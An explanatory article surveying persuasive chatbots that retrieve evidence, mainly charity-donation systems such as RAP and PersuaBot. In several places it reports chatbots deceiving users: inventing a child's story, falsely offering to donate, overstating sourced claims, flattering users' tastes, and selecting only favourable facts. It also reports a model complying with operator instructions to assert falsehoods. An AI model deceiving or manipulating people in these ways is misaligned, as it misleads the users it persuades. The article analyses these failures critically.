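# Persuasive dialogue systems that retrieve evidence

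## What is a grounded persuasive conversation, and why retrieve evidence for one?

Persuasive dialogue systems are chatbots designed to change what a person believes or does. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of machine persuasion on vaccination, politics, online shopping, conspiracy theories and charitable giving. Most recent systems run on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to produce plausible continuations of whatever text it receives. Some also search a collection of texts, the corpus, during the conversation and pass what they find to the model that writes the reply. Researchers call this search retrieval, and a reply is grounded when its factual content is based on the passages found.

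### Whose goal is it?

The persuader, here usually the system, tries to bring about the change in the other person, the persuadee. In *Seamlessly Integrating Factual Information and Social Content with Persuasive Dialogue*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2022) distinguish persuasion from negotiation, which researchers had automated earlier. Negotiators look for terms that both can accept, while a persuader seeks a one-sided change.

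Question answering is even less like persuasive conversation. Someone who asks an assistant when the last train leaves has chosen the goal herself, and the assistant succeeds if its answer is right. In a persuasive conversation, the people who deploy the system choose the goal before it starts. The persuadee may share that goal, reject it, or not know what it is.

Two exchanges in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the chatbot PersuaBot, show how persuading someone differs from answering their questions. In one, a participant worries that donations to a charity get misused. PersuaBot expresses understanding, says that 85% of the charity's spending went to program services in fiscal year 2021, and asks again for a donation. A system built only to answer the question would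 stop at the figure or look for cases of misuse. In the other exchange, a second language model plays a reluctant user who would rather keep the money, and PersuaBot responds to the refusal with a new argument about the tax advantages of giving from a retirement account.

Facts make up only part of a persuasive turn. Chen and colleagues describe persuasive conversations as having a social goal as well as a task goal, since the persuader has to build trust and respond to what the other person has just said. Persuaders do this through acknowledgement, empathy and small talk, which are the social content of a reply and contain no evidence.

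### The PersuasionForGood conversations

Much of the research on charity chatbots goes back to one dataset of conversations in which one person tries to persuade another. For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,285 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and collected 1,017 typed conversations between pairs of them. One person in each pair was randomly chosen to try to persuade the other to donate part of their task payment to Save the Children, an international children's charity. The roles were unequal, as they are in persuasion generally. Persuaders received strategy tips with example sentences, while persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity.

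Each participant wrote at least ten turns, and then both privately entered how much they would give. Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) gave something. The private step mattered because some persuadees did not give what they had agreed to in the chat. In the subset that the researchers studied most closely, 236 persuadees agreed during the chat to donate, but 88 of them gave nothing and another 22 gave less than they had promised.

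That subset consists of 300 conversations in which four research assistants labelled every sentence the persuader wrote. The labels name persuasive strategies, meaning the purpose that a part of a turn serves. There are ten, and these four bear most on what follows:

| Strategy | How it works | Example from the dataset | Labelled sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility appeal | Cites the charity's credentials and results to earn trust | "And the charity is highly rated with many positive rewards." | 779 |
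| Emotion appeal | Arouses empathy, anger or guilt, sometimes through a story | "Millions of children in Syria grow up facing the daily threat of violence." | 237 |
| Self-modeling | The persuader offers to donate, as an example to follow | "I will match your donation." | 150 |
| Personal story | Tells of one person's giving, or of one person whom the charity helped | "My brother and I replaced birthday gifts with charity donations a few years ago." | 91 |

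Credibility appeals are by far the most common strategy, making up about three in ten of the 2,576 sentences that Wang and colleagues found to carry one. But the labels describe a sentence's purpose, and a checkable fact can appear under almost any of them. In the sample conversation that the researchers published, the persuader writes that 1,000 Syrian children were reportedly killed or injured in the first two months of 2018, and the annotators labeled this statistic an emotion appeal. A designer therefore cannot ground only the factual parts of a persuasive turn, because the same sentence is often both factual and emotional.

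Self-modeling raises a different difficulty. A human participant who wrote "I will match your donation" could be telling the truth, but a chatbot has no money to donate, and retrieving evidence cannot make its claim true. Chen and colleagues trained a language model on these conversations as a baseline for their own system, RAP, which combines factual answers and social replies with a planned series of appeals. When a user remarked that many developing countries lack the means to protect children, the baseline replied, "I am going to donate a bit of my money to Save the Children." The reply is false and does not address the user's remark.

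It is unclear how much the choice of strategy matters. Wang and colleagues found that only one strategy, giving practical details about how the donation works, had a statistically significant link to giving, and they noted that people who had already decided to give may have been the ones asking for those details. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) used three language models to label all 10,600 persuader turns in the same 1,017 conversations with a finer scheme of 41 strategies. The broad categories of strategy hardly helped to predict who donated (a pseudo-R² of about 0.015, where 0 would mean no help). Conversations in which the persuader induced guilt ended in a donation 32.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the rest.

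The gap was about the same size whichever model did the labelling, although all three agreed on only 16 conversations as containing guilt. It is also only a correlation, because a persuader may well use guilt when the other person is already refusing. The dataset does not provide good evidence that emotional appeals in themselves raise donations, which matters when considering what a system loses by giving them up.

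### How a language model comes to invent a fact

A language model is trained to produce text that resembles its training data, rather than to look up facts, and a false sentence can resemble that data just as closely as a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

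Birthdays are a hard case because nothing else about a person predicts them. A model can learn spelling from regularities across millions of words, but it has either stored a birthday or it hasn't. Kalai and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a model's error rate when generating statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones. It follows that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, a pretrained model should get wrong at least the fraction of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should invent dates for at least a fifth of them.

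Later training teaches the model to admit ignorance to some extent. But most of the tests developers use to rank models work against this, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model therefore does best by guessing, as a student would on an exam scored the same way.

The aim of persuading can also push a system toward falsehood. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein calls language models "plausibility engines" and argues that giving them any aim other than truth erodes truth. A persuasive system has such an aim by design. Some falsehoods may not come from a gap in the model's knowledge. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 complied more often than its other recent models when an operator instructed it to assert falsehoods that seemed to do little harm.

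OpenAI uses "hallucination" to mean a confident answer that is not true, while other researchers use it to mean text that the training data or the prompt does not support. Here, a claim is any single statement in a reply that somebody could check against evidence, and a hallucinated claim is one that the model made up, with no support in the corpus or in the world.

With retrieval, the model can read the figure in a passage about the charity's accounts instead of recalling it from training. It can also use facts that are too recent or too obscure for its training data, and other people can trace its claims back to the passage. But the model can still misread the passage or add to it, and it still tends to guess when the search finds nothing useful. Even the best combination of model and web search that Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested hallucinated in about 30% of cases on *HalluHard*,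 a set of deliberately difficult questions about law, medicine, research and code.

### The girl called Maria

Furumai and colleagues noticed a kind of invention that the birthday example does not quite capture. When they had a language model raise money for Save the Children, it would generate an inspiring story about Maria, a girl in extreme poverty who had dropped out of school to help her family. In the story, the charity's education programs enabled her to go back. The reply also included the claim that the user's donation could help more children like her.

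The model invented Maria when the conversation reached a point where a fundraiser would tell a story about one child. It was not wrongly answering a factual question. Language models often write fiction, and properly so, when people ask for it, but nothing in a fundraising turn indicates that a story has to be true.

One remedy is to check each claim against a corpus and delete those that fail. Here, that would remove Maria, the invented child, and leave only the number of countries where the charity works and a request for money. Furumai and colleagues argue that this makes the reply less persuasive, which would give anyone running such a system a reason to skip the checking. They also argue that invention works against the persuader, because a user who finds out that Maria isn't real will stop trusting the system. Both arguments are plausible, though the second applies only if the user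 finds out.

PersuaBot keeps the purpose of the deleted passage, which was to tell a story about the charity's impact, and searches the corpus for real material that serves it. In the paper's example, the search returns the story of Maha, aged 10, and her sister Maya, 16, who were injured by a landmine while collecting firewood in Yemen. Their story replaces Maria's, and the closing line now asks the user to help more children like Maha and Maya. Retrieval therefore corrects the model and also gives the persuader a better-documented appeal to the same emotions.

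### Support, truth and a fair picture

Maha and Maya are real sisters whose names have been changed. Save the Children reported in *Children in Yemen face highest risk from landmines and explosive devices* (2023) that Maha lost her left eye and right hand, and that the charity enrolled both sisters in a program of psychological and social support. PersuaBot's version adds that the girls "overcame their trauma". On its page *What is happening in Yemen?*, the charity reports that Maha is back at school on crutches and that getting there has become difficult. Furumai and colleagues do not identify the page their search returned, so the phrase about overcoming trauma may be the charity's or the model's.

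Comparing the sentence with the retrieved passage would settle which it was. This comparison tests whether the text supports the claim, and the result can depend on which text is consulted. PersuaBot's reply also credits the charity with having "saved" over a billion children. On its American website, from which the researchers built their corpus, the charity now writes of having "changed the lives" of over a billion, while its Philippine branch writes "saved and improved the lives" in *Our Centenary*. A strict checker might reject the claim based on the first wording and accept it based on the second, even though what happened to the children is the same.

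A supported claim is not necessarily true. The American site also calls giving to Save the Children "one of the world's best investments". A chatbot that repeated this would be making a supported claim, but checking whether it is true would require comparing the charity with other uses of the money, and the charity's own opinion is poor evidence for that. A claim can also be true without being supported, since a model may correctly state from memory something that the corpus doesn't contain. Maria's story doesn't fit that description. The charity counts 105.9 million children whom it and its partners helped in 2023, and some girl among them very probably did return to school much as Maria did. The general pattern may be true, but the reply still presented someone who did not exist as an actual child.

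A reply can mislead even if every claim in it is supported and true, because the persuader chooses which claims to make. The participant who was afraid that donations get misused had asked whether anybody ever misused the money. Even if the 85% figure is exactly right, it only shows how the charity classifies its spending, and leaves open both her question and whether the programs worked. Presenting true evidence for a conclusion while leaving out relevant evidence against it is called one-sided selection. Using true statements to create a false impression is called paltering. Checking claims one at a time will catch neither, because the problem is missing information, which is unlikely to appear in a corpus that consists of the charity's own website.

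A persuadee who knows that she is talking to a fundraiser would not expect to hear the other side, and Wang and colleagues held that people should know what kind of system they are dealing with. But Furumai and colleagues observed that the participants who rated PersuaBot and its rivals assumed that what the chatbots told them was factual. People who assume this have little reason to ask what else the search might have found when they are given an accurate figure with a source.

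## How did early systems combine facts, social replies and a persuasive plan?

The earliest persuasive chatbots had little chance to invent facts, because they chose each reply from a stock of arguments that people had written in advance. The survey *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024) lists eight chatbots designed to persuade, from papers published between 2008 and 2022, on topics including desert survival and nuclear energy. All eight relied mainly on retrieving prewritten replies, whereas in later systems a language model reads a retrieved passage and writes a new reply.

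### Arguments from a crowd

One of the eight encourages people to eat less meat. Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*. To build it, they asked 40 meat eaters for their reasons and grouped most of the 111 answers into six, the most common being that meat tastes good. Other meat eaters and some vegetarians wrote counterarguments, and further participants voted for those that put their message across best. The researchers acknowledge that nobody checked whether the counterarguments were true, and warn that a popular argument may contain wrong information.

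The chatbot asked users whether they cared more about their health or about the environment and animals, and then presented twelve counterarguments, one at a time, for them to accept or reject. It did not interpret anything that users typed. Half of the 200 users saw twelve arguments about the concern they had chosen, while the other half saw six on each concern. Before and after the chat, users rated on a five-step scale how likely they were to consider eating less meat. Of the 100 users who saw only matched arguments, 50 moved up the scale and none moved down, compared with 20 up and 10 down among those who saw mixed arguments.

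Users in both groups rejected about a third of the counterarguments, so the matched ones do not seem to have been more believable. They probably worked better because people cared about the subject. A persuader can apparently do much better by choosing which arguments to use, without improving the evidence behind any of them.

The next chatbot, described in Chalaguine and Hunter's (2020) *A Persuasive Chatbot using a Crowd-Sourced Argument Graph and Concerns*, let people type their own arguments and tried to persuade them that UK universities should keep their fees. Its corpus was an argument graph, in which 1,288 arguments from crowdworkers were joined by arrows showing which argument attacks which. For example, one argument might be that universities need fees to keep running. A second argument, that the government should pay, could attack the first. A third could attack the second on the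 grounds that people who never went to university would then pay for those who did.

To find a reply, the chatbot turned the user's argument into a vector *u*, a list of numbers that represents the text, and compared it with the vector *v* of each stored argument by cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The value is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions. The chatbot took the closest stored argument and replied with one that attacked it. One version picked the attacking argument at random. The other first classified the user's concern, such as student debt or fairness, and looked for an attacking argument about the same concern. When the search found nothing suitable, the chatbot used one of seven general arguments for keeping the fees.

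After talking to the version that matched concerns, 23 of 50 people had moved towards the chatbot's view, compared with 4 of 50 for the random version. The difference is large, but the two groups may not have been alike. Chalaguine and Hunter trained their concern classifier partly on conversations with the random version, so those conversations came first, and people were probably not assigned to the two versions at random. The matching was also limited, since seven of the twelve arguments in an average conversation were the general ones. No more people felt understood by the matching version than by the random one.

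The graph contains arguments for and against fees, but the chatbot used those against only to recognise what the user was saying and look up a rebuttal. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (2021) describes another system for the same topic that added a plan. It modelled what the user believed and cared about, and searched possible continuations of the conversation for the most promising argument. But its users had to pick their replies from a menu.

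### How RAP puts a turn together

RAP (Response-Agenda Pushing), which Chen and colleagues presented in 2022, follows a plan while letting people type whatever they like. In each turn, one program writes a response to the user, another writes text that carries out the next step of the plan, and RAP joins the two.

A dispatcher first classifies the user's latest message. It sends questions about the charity to the factual answer module and comments that show some engagement to the social response module. It sends minimal replies, such as "I see", to neither module.

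The factual answer module converts the user's question into a vector with Sentence-BERT, a language model that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. It uses cosine similarity to find the closest question in a stored list of questions and answers, and returns its answer. Someone who asks how much of the money gets to the children could therefore receive the stored answer to a question about the share of donations spent on programs, although the two questions share few words.

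RAP's social response module is BlenderBot 2.0, a general conversational model with long-term memory and web search. It generates a reply from the conversation so far, with no extra training for persuasion. RAP discards the reply if BlenderBot labels it as potentially unsafe.

The agenda module always adds its own text, whether or not the other two modules have written anything. It is a version of BART, a fairly small language model, that Chen and colleagues trained further on the labelled PersuasionForGood conversations. BART receives the conversation, anything the other modules have just written, and the name of the next strategy. The plan starts with a greeting and questions about the charity and the user, followed by appeals to credibility, emotion and logic. The chatbot then offers to donate, suggests that even a small amount helps, tells a personal story, asks for a donation and says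 goodbye.

This order is the same for every user because it follows what human persuaders most often did at each point in their conversations. RAP therefore adapts its answers to the user but not its strategy. The university-fees chatbot, by contrast, had no fixed order and chose each argument to suit the user's concern.

RAP's response to the remark about developing countries shows how its modules divided the work. The baseline had answered the same remark with an offer to donate. RAP's social module agreed with the remark and mentioned war zones. The agenda module, which had that reply in its input, continued with how hard it is to imagine a child growing up under the threat of violence. The emotional appeal was due at about that point anyway, but it read as part of the answer.

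### Keeping the model to the plan

BART often ignores the strategy named in its input, so Chen and colleagues changed how they trained it. A language model learns by predicting each word of the training text, and the loss is a number that measures how badly it does so. RAP starts from this loss, summed over the training text:

L_c = −Σ log p(x_i | x_<i, c)

Here x_i is the word at position i, x_<i stands for the words before it, and c is the planned strategy. The more probability the model gives to the words that the human persuader actually wrote, the lower the loss. To this the researchers add a penalty:

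L_p = L_c + α·[f(y) ≠ c]

The model generates the text y, and f is a separate classifier that predicts which strategy a text uses. The square bracket equals 1 if the prediction differs from the planned strategy c, and 0 if it matches. The number α sets the penalty for a mismatch. For example, suppose L_c is 2, α is 0.5, and the planned strategy is a credibility appeal. If the classifier labels the text an emotional appeal, the loss rises to 2.5. If it labels the text a credibility appeal, the loss stays at 2.

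With the penalty, BART followed the planned strategy in about 62% of test cases, compared with at most 30% without it. The formula alone does not explain this improvement, because models normally learn by following the slope of the loss, and the bracket has no slope since it jumps straight from 0 to 1. The researchers also tuned α and other settings during training, so some of the gain may have come from well-chosen settings.

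The 62% probably understates how well the module keeps to the plan, because the classifier makes many mistakes. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, is 0.66. In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Controllable Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Generation through Prompting* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers judged replies for 100 turns from the PersuasionForGood conversations. They found that 88% of the agenda module's replies fitted the intended strategy, compared with 83% of the human persuaders' replies. People evidently disagree about which strategy a sentence uses, and those disagreements carry over to a model trained on their labels.

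### Where RAP's facts came from

RAP reused answers that human persuaders had typed in response to persuadees' questions in the training conversations. Some persuaders may have copied from the charity's website, while others may have relied on memory or guessed. Chen and colleagues do not describe checking the answers against an outside source.

RAP grounds its factual answers in retrieved text, but that text is evidence only that a persuader once wrote it. In one sample conversation, the user asks for a link and RAP replies, "I sure do as a matter of fact", followed by a web address, which sounds like one participant chatting to another. Only RAP's social module could look anything up outside the dataset, through BlenderBot's web search.

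The system also retrieved stored answers only when the user asked a question. The agenda module generated its credibility appeals and personal stories using only what it had learned in training, so many of the claims meant to persuade were not based on retrieved text.

This arrangement had trouble when a participant mentioned the children in Ukraine, a country that never appears in the training conversations. BlenderBot produced no reply that passed its safety filter, so the agenda module generated a reply claiming to worry about the children in Iraq, Afghanistan, Syria and Libya too, and to be about to donate. RAP made the same false offer in the other sample conversation, because the offer is a step in its plan, and that user replied, "You encourage me to get into the habit of donating as well."

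### What the students thought of it

To test RAP, Chen and colleagues recruited 111 students from a university course on language processing and kept the 108 who could say which charity the chatbot had talked about. Random assignment put 51 of them with the baseline, which was the BART model on its own, and 57 with RAP. The students knew that they were talking to a chatbot. After seven to ten turns, they rated it from 1 to 5 on eleven statements, including these:

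| The chatbot ... | Baseline (51) | All RAP users (57) | RAP, social module used (51) | RAP, factual module used (33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is competent | 2.53 | 3.00 | 2.98 | 3.03 |
| is confident | 3.35 | 3.72 | 3.71 | 3.76 |
| is friendly | 3.16 | 3.39 | 3.41 | 3.58 |
| is persuasive | 2.63 | 2.72 | 2.65 | 2.70 |
| increased my intention to donate | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.33 |
| was dishonest | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

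Only the differences in competence and confidence between RAP and the baseline were statistically significant at the 5% level. RAP's users also wrote more, averaging 5.75 words per turn against 3.70. Persuasiveness and intention to donate barely differed between the systems, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Given how much the ratings varied, the true difference in persuasiveness could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.5. Nobody was asked for money, and in the earlier PersuasionForGood conversations, people who agreed to donate often didn't.

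Students rated whether the chatbot seemed competent or dishonest, but the experiment did not check its claims. A chatbot can seem more competent without becoming more accurate. Furumai and colleagues later checked the claims of a RAP-based system with a newer language model, and 79.9% passed.

The students triggered the factual module themselves by asking questions, so the last column of the table doesn't isolate the effect of giving people facts. Friendliness is highest in that column, and Chen and colleagues suggest that answering people's questions may make them feel heard. But people who ask about a charity may already be more interested in it, or more sociable, and might have rated any chatbot higher. The baseline column includes both such people and others who asked nothing.

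The study randomly assigned people to RAP or a baseline system, but did not randomise which of RAP's modules they encountered. Almost every conversation that used the factual module also used the social one, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Switching off the factual module for a random half of RAP's users would properly test its effect, but the researchers say they had too few participants to do this. The randomised comparison with the baseline cannot isolate the effect of the facts either, because RAP also added social replies and its turns were about 50% longer.

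In their follow-up, Chen, Yu and colleagues replaced BART with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that follows written instructions, and no longer needed the penalty. They kept the fixed plan and the stored answers, and put a plain direction such as "The Persuader uses a logical appeal" in the model's prompt, along with some background facts about the charity. Crowdworkers found this version more convincing than the original RAP (4.29 against 3.77) and a stronger reason for donating (4.19 against 3.60). They also rated it more persuasive (4.06 against 3.83), but this difference was not significant.

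Better writing probably explains much of the improvement, since the stored answers were the same, though the background facts may have helped. The crowdworkers rated the original RAP 3.83 for persuasiveness, while the students had rated it 2.72. Such scores depend so much on the raters that comparing them across studies is of little use.

### Searching Wikipedia or searching arguments

RAP's experiment could not show whether the choice of corpus matters. In *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues*, Farag, Brand and colleagues (2023) compared two chatbots that searched different corpora. The researchers aimed to make people more understanding of those who disagree with them, rather than to change their opinions. They first had five postgraduate students take the chatbot's place in 183 typed conversations about veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccination, with participants who did not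 know that a person was replying.

The students could draw on thousands of arguments for and against each position, most of them from the debate website Kialo. They used one of these arguments in about two-thirds of their replies, and reworded it three times out of four.

One of the chatbots, wiki-bot, retrieved passages from Wikipedia and passed them to a BART model, which wrote the reply. The other, argu-bot, was the same model after further training on the students' conversations, and it searched the collected arguments instead. Argu-bot also learned how far to rely on the argument it had found, by blending two predictions for each word:

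P(word) = g·P(word | conversation) + (1 − g)·P(word | conversation, argument)

The model relies on the retrieved argument when g is close to 0 and largely ignores it when g is close to 1, which suits a question or an acknowledgement. RAP's dispatcher makes a similar choice by sending the user's message to one module or another, whereas argu-bot learned the balance from examples. It did not learn this balance very well, and relied on the arguments where the students would also have asked questions.

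Each chatbot then held 150 conversations. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale whether people on the other side had good reasons for their position. The average rating rose by 0.22 with argu-bot and 0.226 with wiki-bot, compared with 0.081 after 50 conversations with a control chatbot about holidays and weekends. It had risen by 0.35 with the students, the only result significantly better than the control. Participants found argu-bot more persuasive than wiki-bot (4.33 against 3.71 out of 7) and more knowledgeable (5.32 against 4.45), but it did not improve their view of the other side any more than wiki-bot did.

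A chatbot can seem knowledgeable and still be wrong. The vaccination arguments included 479 written by participants in a study of anti-vaccination attitudes. Farag and colleagues told participants that nobody had fact-checked the chatbots' statements, and did not measure accuracy themselves. Wiki-bot used Wikipedia, a more reliable corpus, but still told one participant that the typhoid vaccine comes from "Streptococcus aureus". No such bacterium exists, and typhoid is a *Salmonella* infection. After that conversation, the participant had a higher opinion of the other side's reasons than before.

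## How do language-model systems find evidence for a persuasive turn?

RAP looked up stored facts only when a user asked a question. PersuaBot also searches for material to use in its own appeals.

Furumai and colleagues built PersuaBot as a chain of prompts to an existing model, either GPT-3.5 or Llama 3, both far weaker than current models. Each prompt contains a few worked examples, all about charity donations, and they did not train the model on persuasive conversations. They also used the same prompts for versions that promote travel to Japan and healthier habits. A builder can adapt the chatbot to a new cause mostly by changing the task instruction and the corpus.

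### One turn, from draft to final text

In the example that produced Maria, the invented schoolgirl, the user says she may not understand complex international situations and asks what Save the Children does. The model drafts a reply from memory, following an instruction to persuade her to donate. Under the same instruction, the model should press for a monthly or larger donation if a user already likes the idea.

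A second prompt has the model split the draft into parts and name the strategy behind each. The model makes up these labels, whereas RAP used a fixed list, and they can be quite specific ("tell an impact story of an individual"). In simulated conversations about the charity, GPT-3.5 produced 1,714 labels, which the researchers grouped into 72 techniques with GPT-4's help.

PersuaBot then breaks each part into separate claims and searches the corpus for evidence about each claim. The search model, ColBERT, compares texts word by word, which is finer than RAP's method of turning a whole question into one vector. The language model reads the passages that come back and decides whether they support the claim. Parts that contain no claims skip this check. The Maria draft had three parts:

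| Part of the draft | Strategy label | Result of the check | What the final reply contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity works in over 100 countries | Share the organization's reach and impact | Supported | The same fact, plus the billion children "saved" |
| Maria goes back to school with the charity's help | Tell an impact story | Not supported | Maha and Maya receive treatment after a landmine injures them |
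| "Your donation can help more children like Maria achieve their dreams." | Emphasize the impact of donation | Not checked | "Your donation can save more children like Maha and Maya." |

PersuaBot doesn't check the last sentence because it treats that sentence as non-factual. But someone could check whether a donation can save children like these by investigating what the charity does with the money. The new wording is also a stronger promise than the old one.

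Searching for a girl named Maria might find nothing useful, since she does not exist. To find a replacement, PersuaBot gives the model the unsupported part, its strategy label and the charity's name, and prompts it for the information the part was meant to provide. The model writes its answer as a web query, here "Inspiring stories of children saved by Save the Children", although the search covers only the corpus. If the search finds nothing suitable, PersuaBot drops that strategy from the reply.

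Furumai and colleagues compare the query to one a user might write if she wanted to hear something convincing. That is a fair description, but a user who was still deciding might also ask how typical such stories are, and no strategy label would lead to that question.

A separate module handles the user's questions. In the example, it searches for "Save the Children's activities" and finds the statement about a billion children. This module does nothing when the user greets the chatbot, comments on something or expresses an opinion. A user who remarks that charities waste money, without asking a question, would apparently get only the evidence retrieved for the model's own strategies.

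A final prompt lists the strategies and the facts found for each, and the model writes a new reply of a set length, about 75 words in the worked example. The prompt's instructions are to use every listed strategy but only the facts needed, to add no facts beyond those listed, and to say something like "I'm not sure" if the facts do not answer the user's question.

Rewriting the whole reply keeps it consistent but can introduce new errors, and Furumai and colleagues describe no check after this step. One of their own worked examples overstates a claim. The facts supplied about Amber, a mother in West Virginia, include that children in a preschool program have "a higher chance" of breaking the cycle of poverty, but the sample reply describes the program as simply "breaking the cycle of poverty". A language model that imitates this example will learn to drop the qualification.

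Even so, 94.3% of the claims that PersuaBot made to real users passed the researchers' fact-check. What passing meant depended on the corpus.

### Three official websites

Furumai and colleagues gave PersuaBot a different corpus for each task, using unedited text from three sources: the charity's website, the Japan National Tourism Organization's English site, and the respiratory virus pages of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The charity wants donations and the tourism organisation wants visitors. The CDC has nothing to sell, but its pages also recommend the behaviour that the chatbot is promoting. Checking a claim against such a corpus shows whether the chatbot has reported the organisation's account correctly.

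A tourism board's website has little information for people who prefer to stay at home. When a simulated user described himself as a homebody and asked for familiar things to do at home, PersuaBot first suggested hot springs and a stay in the countryside, then fell back on virtual tours and Japanese cooking. It had been instructed not to give up on users who had no interest in travelling.

Another simulated user did not want to discuss health and asked about recent technological innovations. PersuaBot replied that the CDC had published two reports on using genomic surveillance to track a new variant. It added that such advances were making healthcare more convenient and accessible for everyone, which tracking a variant does not do. The search had found a fact on roughly the right subject, and the model added a reason for the user to care about it.

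### Reports of missing material

When PersuaBot drops a strategy for lack of evidence, it writes a report for its developers. The report contains the conversation, the strategy, the sentence that the model would have used and the failed query.

In one conversation, a user asked how Save the Children promotes gender equality in education. The model drafted a sentence naming two of the charity's programs, including Literacy Boost. PersuaBot could not find support for the sentence and discarded the strategy of giving specific examples. After reading the report, the researchers added material from the charity's website to the corpus. When asked the same question again, PersuaBot named Literacy Boost and cited a gender-fairness certification and the story of Roja, a five-year-old girl at one of the charity's early childhood centres in Cambodia.

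The draft was right that the program existed, and the check failed because the corpus was incomplete. A system that relies on a closed corpus therefore deletes some true statements as well, which the percentage of supported claims does not show. Developers can use the reports to find the gaps in the corpus. But Roja's attendance at a preschool is weak evidence about gender equality, and it was useful because the persuader lacked an example.

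In another report, the check worked as intended. PersuaBot was seeking donations for Doctors Without Borders from a user who wanted to support military heritage. It drafted a reminder that the organisation also treats military personnel, but dropped the point after finding nothing about it in the corpus. A developer who reads this report could add a page on the subject to the corpus, if one exists, or conclude that the charity is a poor match for this donor.

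Every report starts from an argument the chatbot was trying to make, so a corpus that grows in response to these reports will fill up with material that helps the persuader.

### WikiChat searches before it writes

PersuaBot's method of checking claims came from *WikiChat* (Semnani, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier chatbot built to inform people and based on the English Wikipedia. Semnani also worked on PersuaBot. The two systems share several parts but put them in a different order.

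WikiChat first searches for information based on what the user has just said. A question triggers a search, as does a remark such as "I really like Stephen Curry" (a basketball player) if a good response would need outside information. The model also notes in the query whether the user needs the latest information or something about a particular year. It then condenses the retrieved passages into a list of relevant points.

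The model then drafts its own reply. This draft is useful because it can include conclusions that a search on the user's words would not find, such as whether Apple will remain a major technology company. WikiChat splits the draft into claims, searches for evidence on each, and keeps only the claims that the evidence supports. It writes a new reply from these claims and the points it found earlier. Finally, the model scores the new reply for relevance, naturalness, repetition and temporal accuracy, and revises it.

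WikiChat would delete the mention of Maria without searching for another child's story, because it doesn't record why the model mentioned her. Its reply would still use the first search's results to describe the charity's activities, which the user had asked about.

Furumai and colleagues tested WikiChat as a fundraiser by giving it the same instruction and corpus as PersuaBot. People rated it less persuasive than PersuaBot (3.1 against 3.9 out of 5), and one complained that "I was the one having to get the chatbot to tell me positive things". That is a reasonable criticism of a fundraiser, but someone who wants to make up her own mind about a charity may prefer a chatbot that waits for her questions.

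Both chatbots call a language model many times per reply, which makes them slow and expensive. Semnani and colleagues trained a much smaller model to do all of WikiChat's stages itself, using inputs and outputs recorded at every stage of a GPT-4 version. The smaller model replied 3.2 times faster, but the share of accurate claims in simulated conversations fell from 97.3% to 91.1%.

### Facts first, then a strategy

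PersuaBot chooses a kind of appeal before checking whether there is evidence for it. *Beyond Persuasion* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reverses this order in PC-CRS, a chatbot that recommends films. After picking a film, PC-CRS retrieves the film's details from a database. The language model receives these details along with the conversation, then chooses one of six strategies. Most of the strategies need a particular kind of fact. Social proof needs ratings or reviews, for example, and evidence-based persuasion might use awards. Having the details first should make the model less likely to plan an appeal to awards for a film that has won none.

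In PC-CRS, a language model writes an explanation of why the user should watch a film. A critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, then compares the explanation with the film's details. The critic's input excludes the conversation, so the user's tastes cannot influence the check. If the critic finds an error, a third prompt rewrites the explanation. PC-CRS repeats this at most twice and then sends the explanation, even if the critic might still find an error.

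Keeping the user's tastes from the critic matters because Qin and colleagues found that, in an older recommender called InterCRS, less credible explanations resembled the user's messages more closely, and the film's details less closely, than credible ones did. For example, a user who says she likes humour may be told that a thriller is funny. The researchers suspect that models learn to do this from training that rewards them for pleasing people.

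To measure persuasiveness, they had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 5 how much it would want to watch a film. It gave a rating after reading only the title (i_pre), another after reading the chatbot's explanation (i_post), and a third after reading the film's full details (i_true). The score is:

Persuasiveness = 1 − (i_true − i_post) / (i_true − i_pre)

The score is the change in rating after the explanation, as a share of the change that full information would produce. Suppose the ratings are 2 for the title, 3 after the explanation and 4 with all the details. The explanation has produced half of the justified rise in interest, so it scores 50%. Tying the score to an informed judgement is a good idea, but the formula as written does not penalise every exaggeration. If the explanation had raised the rating to 5, one point above the fully informed rating, it would score 150%.

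In two sets of test conversations, language models played the users. PC-CRS scored about 82% for persuasiveness on both sets, against 77% and 80% for the best rival on each. GPT-4 also rated credibility from 1 to 5, giving PC-CRS 4.15 and 4.20, against 3.87 and 3.85. Human raters agreed moderately well with GPT-4 (correlations of about 0.6) and also preferred PC-CRS in direct comparisons.

When Qin and colleagues put moderately credible explanations for recommendations through extra rounds of criticism, the explanations became more credible but sometimes less persuasive, often because the model had simply deleted the false part. This is some evidence for Furumai and colleagues' earlier argument that deletion makes a response less persuasive, at least as GPT-4 judges persuasion. PC-CRS does not search for a replacement for a deleted claim as PersuaBot does, but it may need one less often because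 it starts from the film's details.

### Selling a house with its own data

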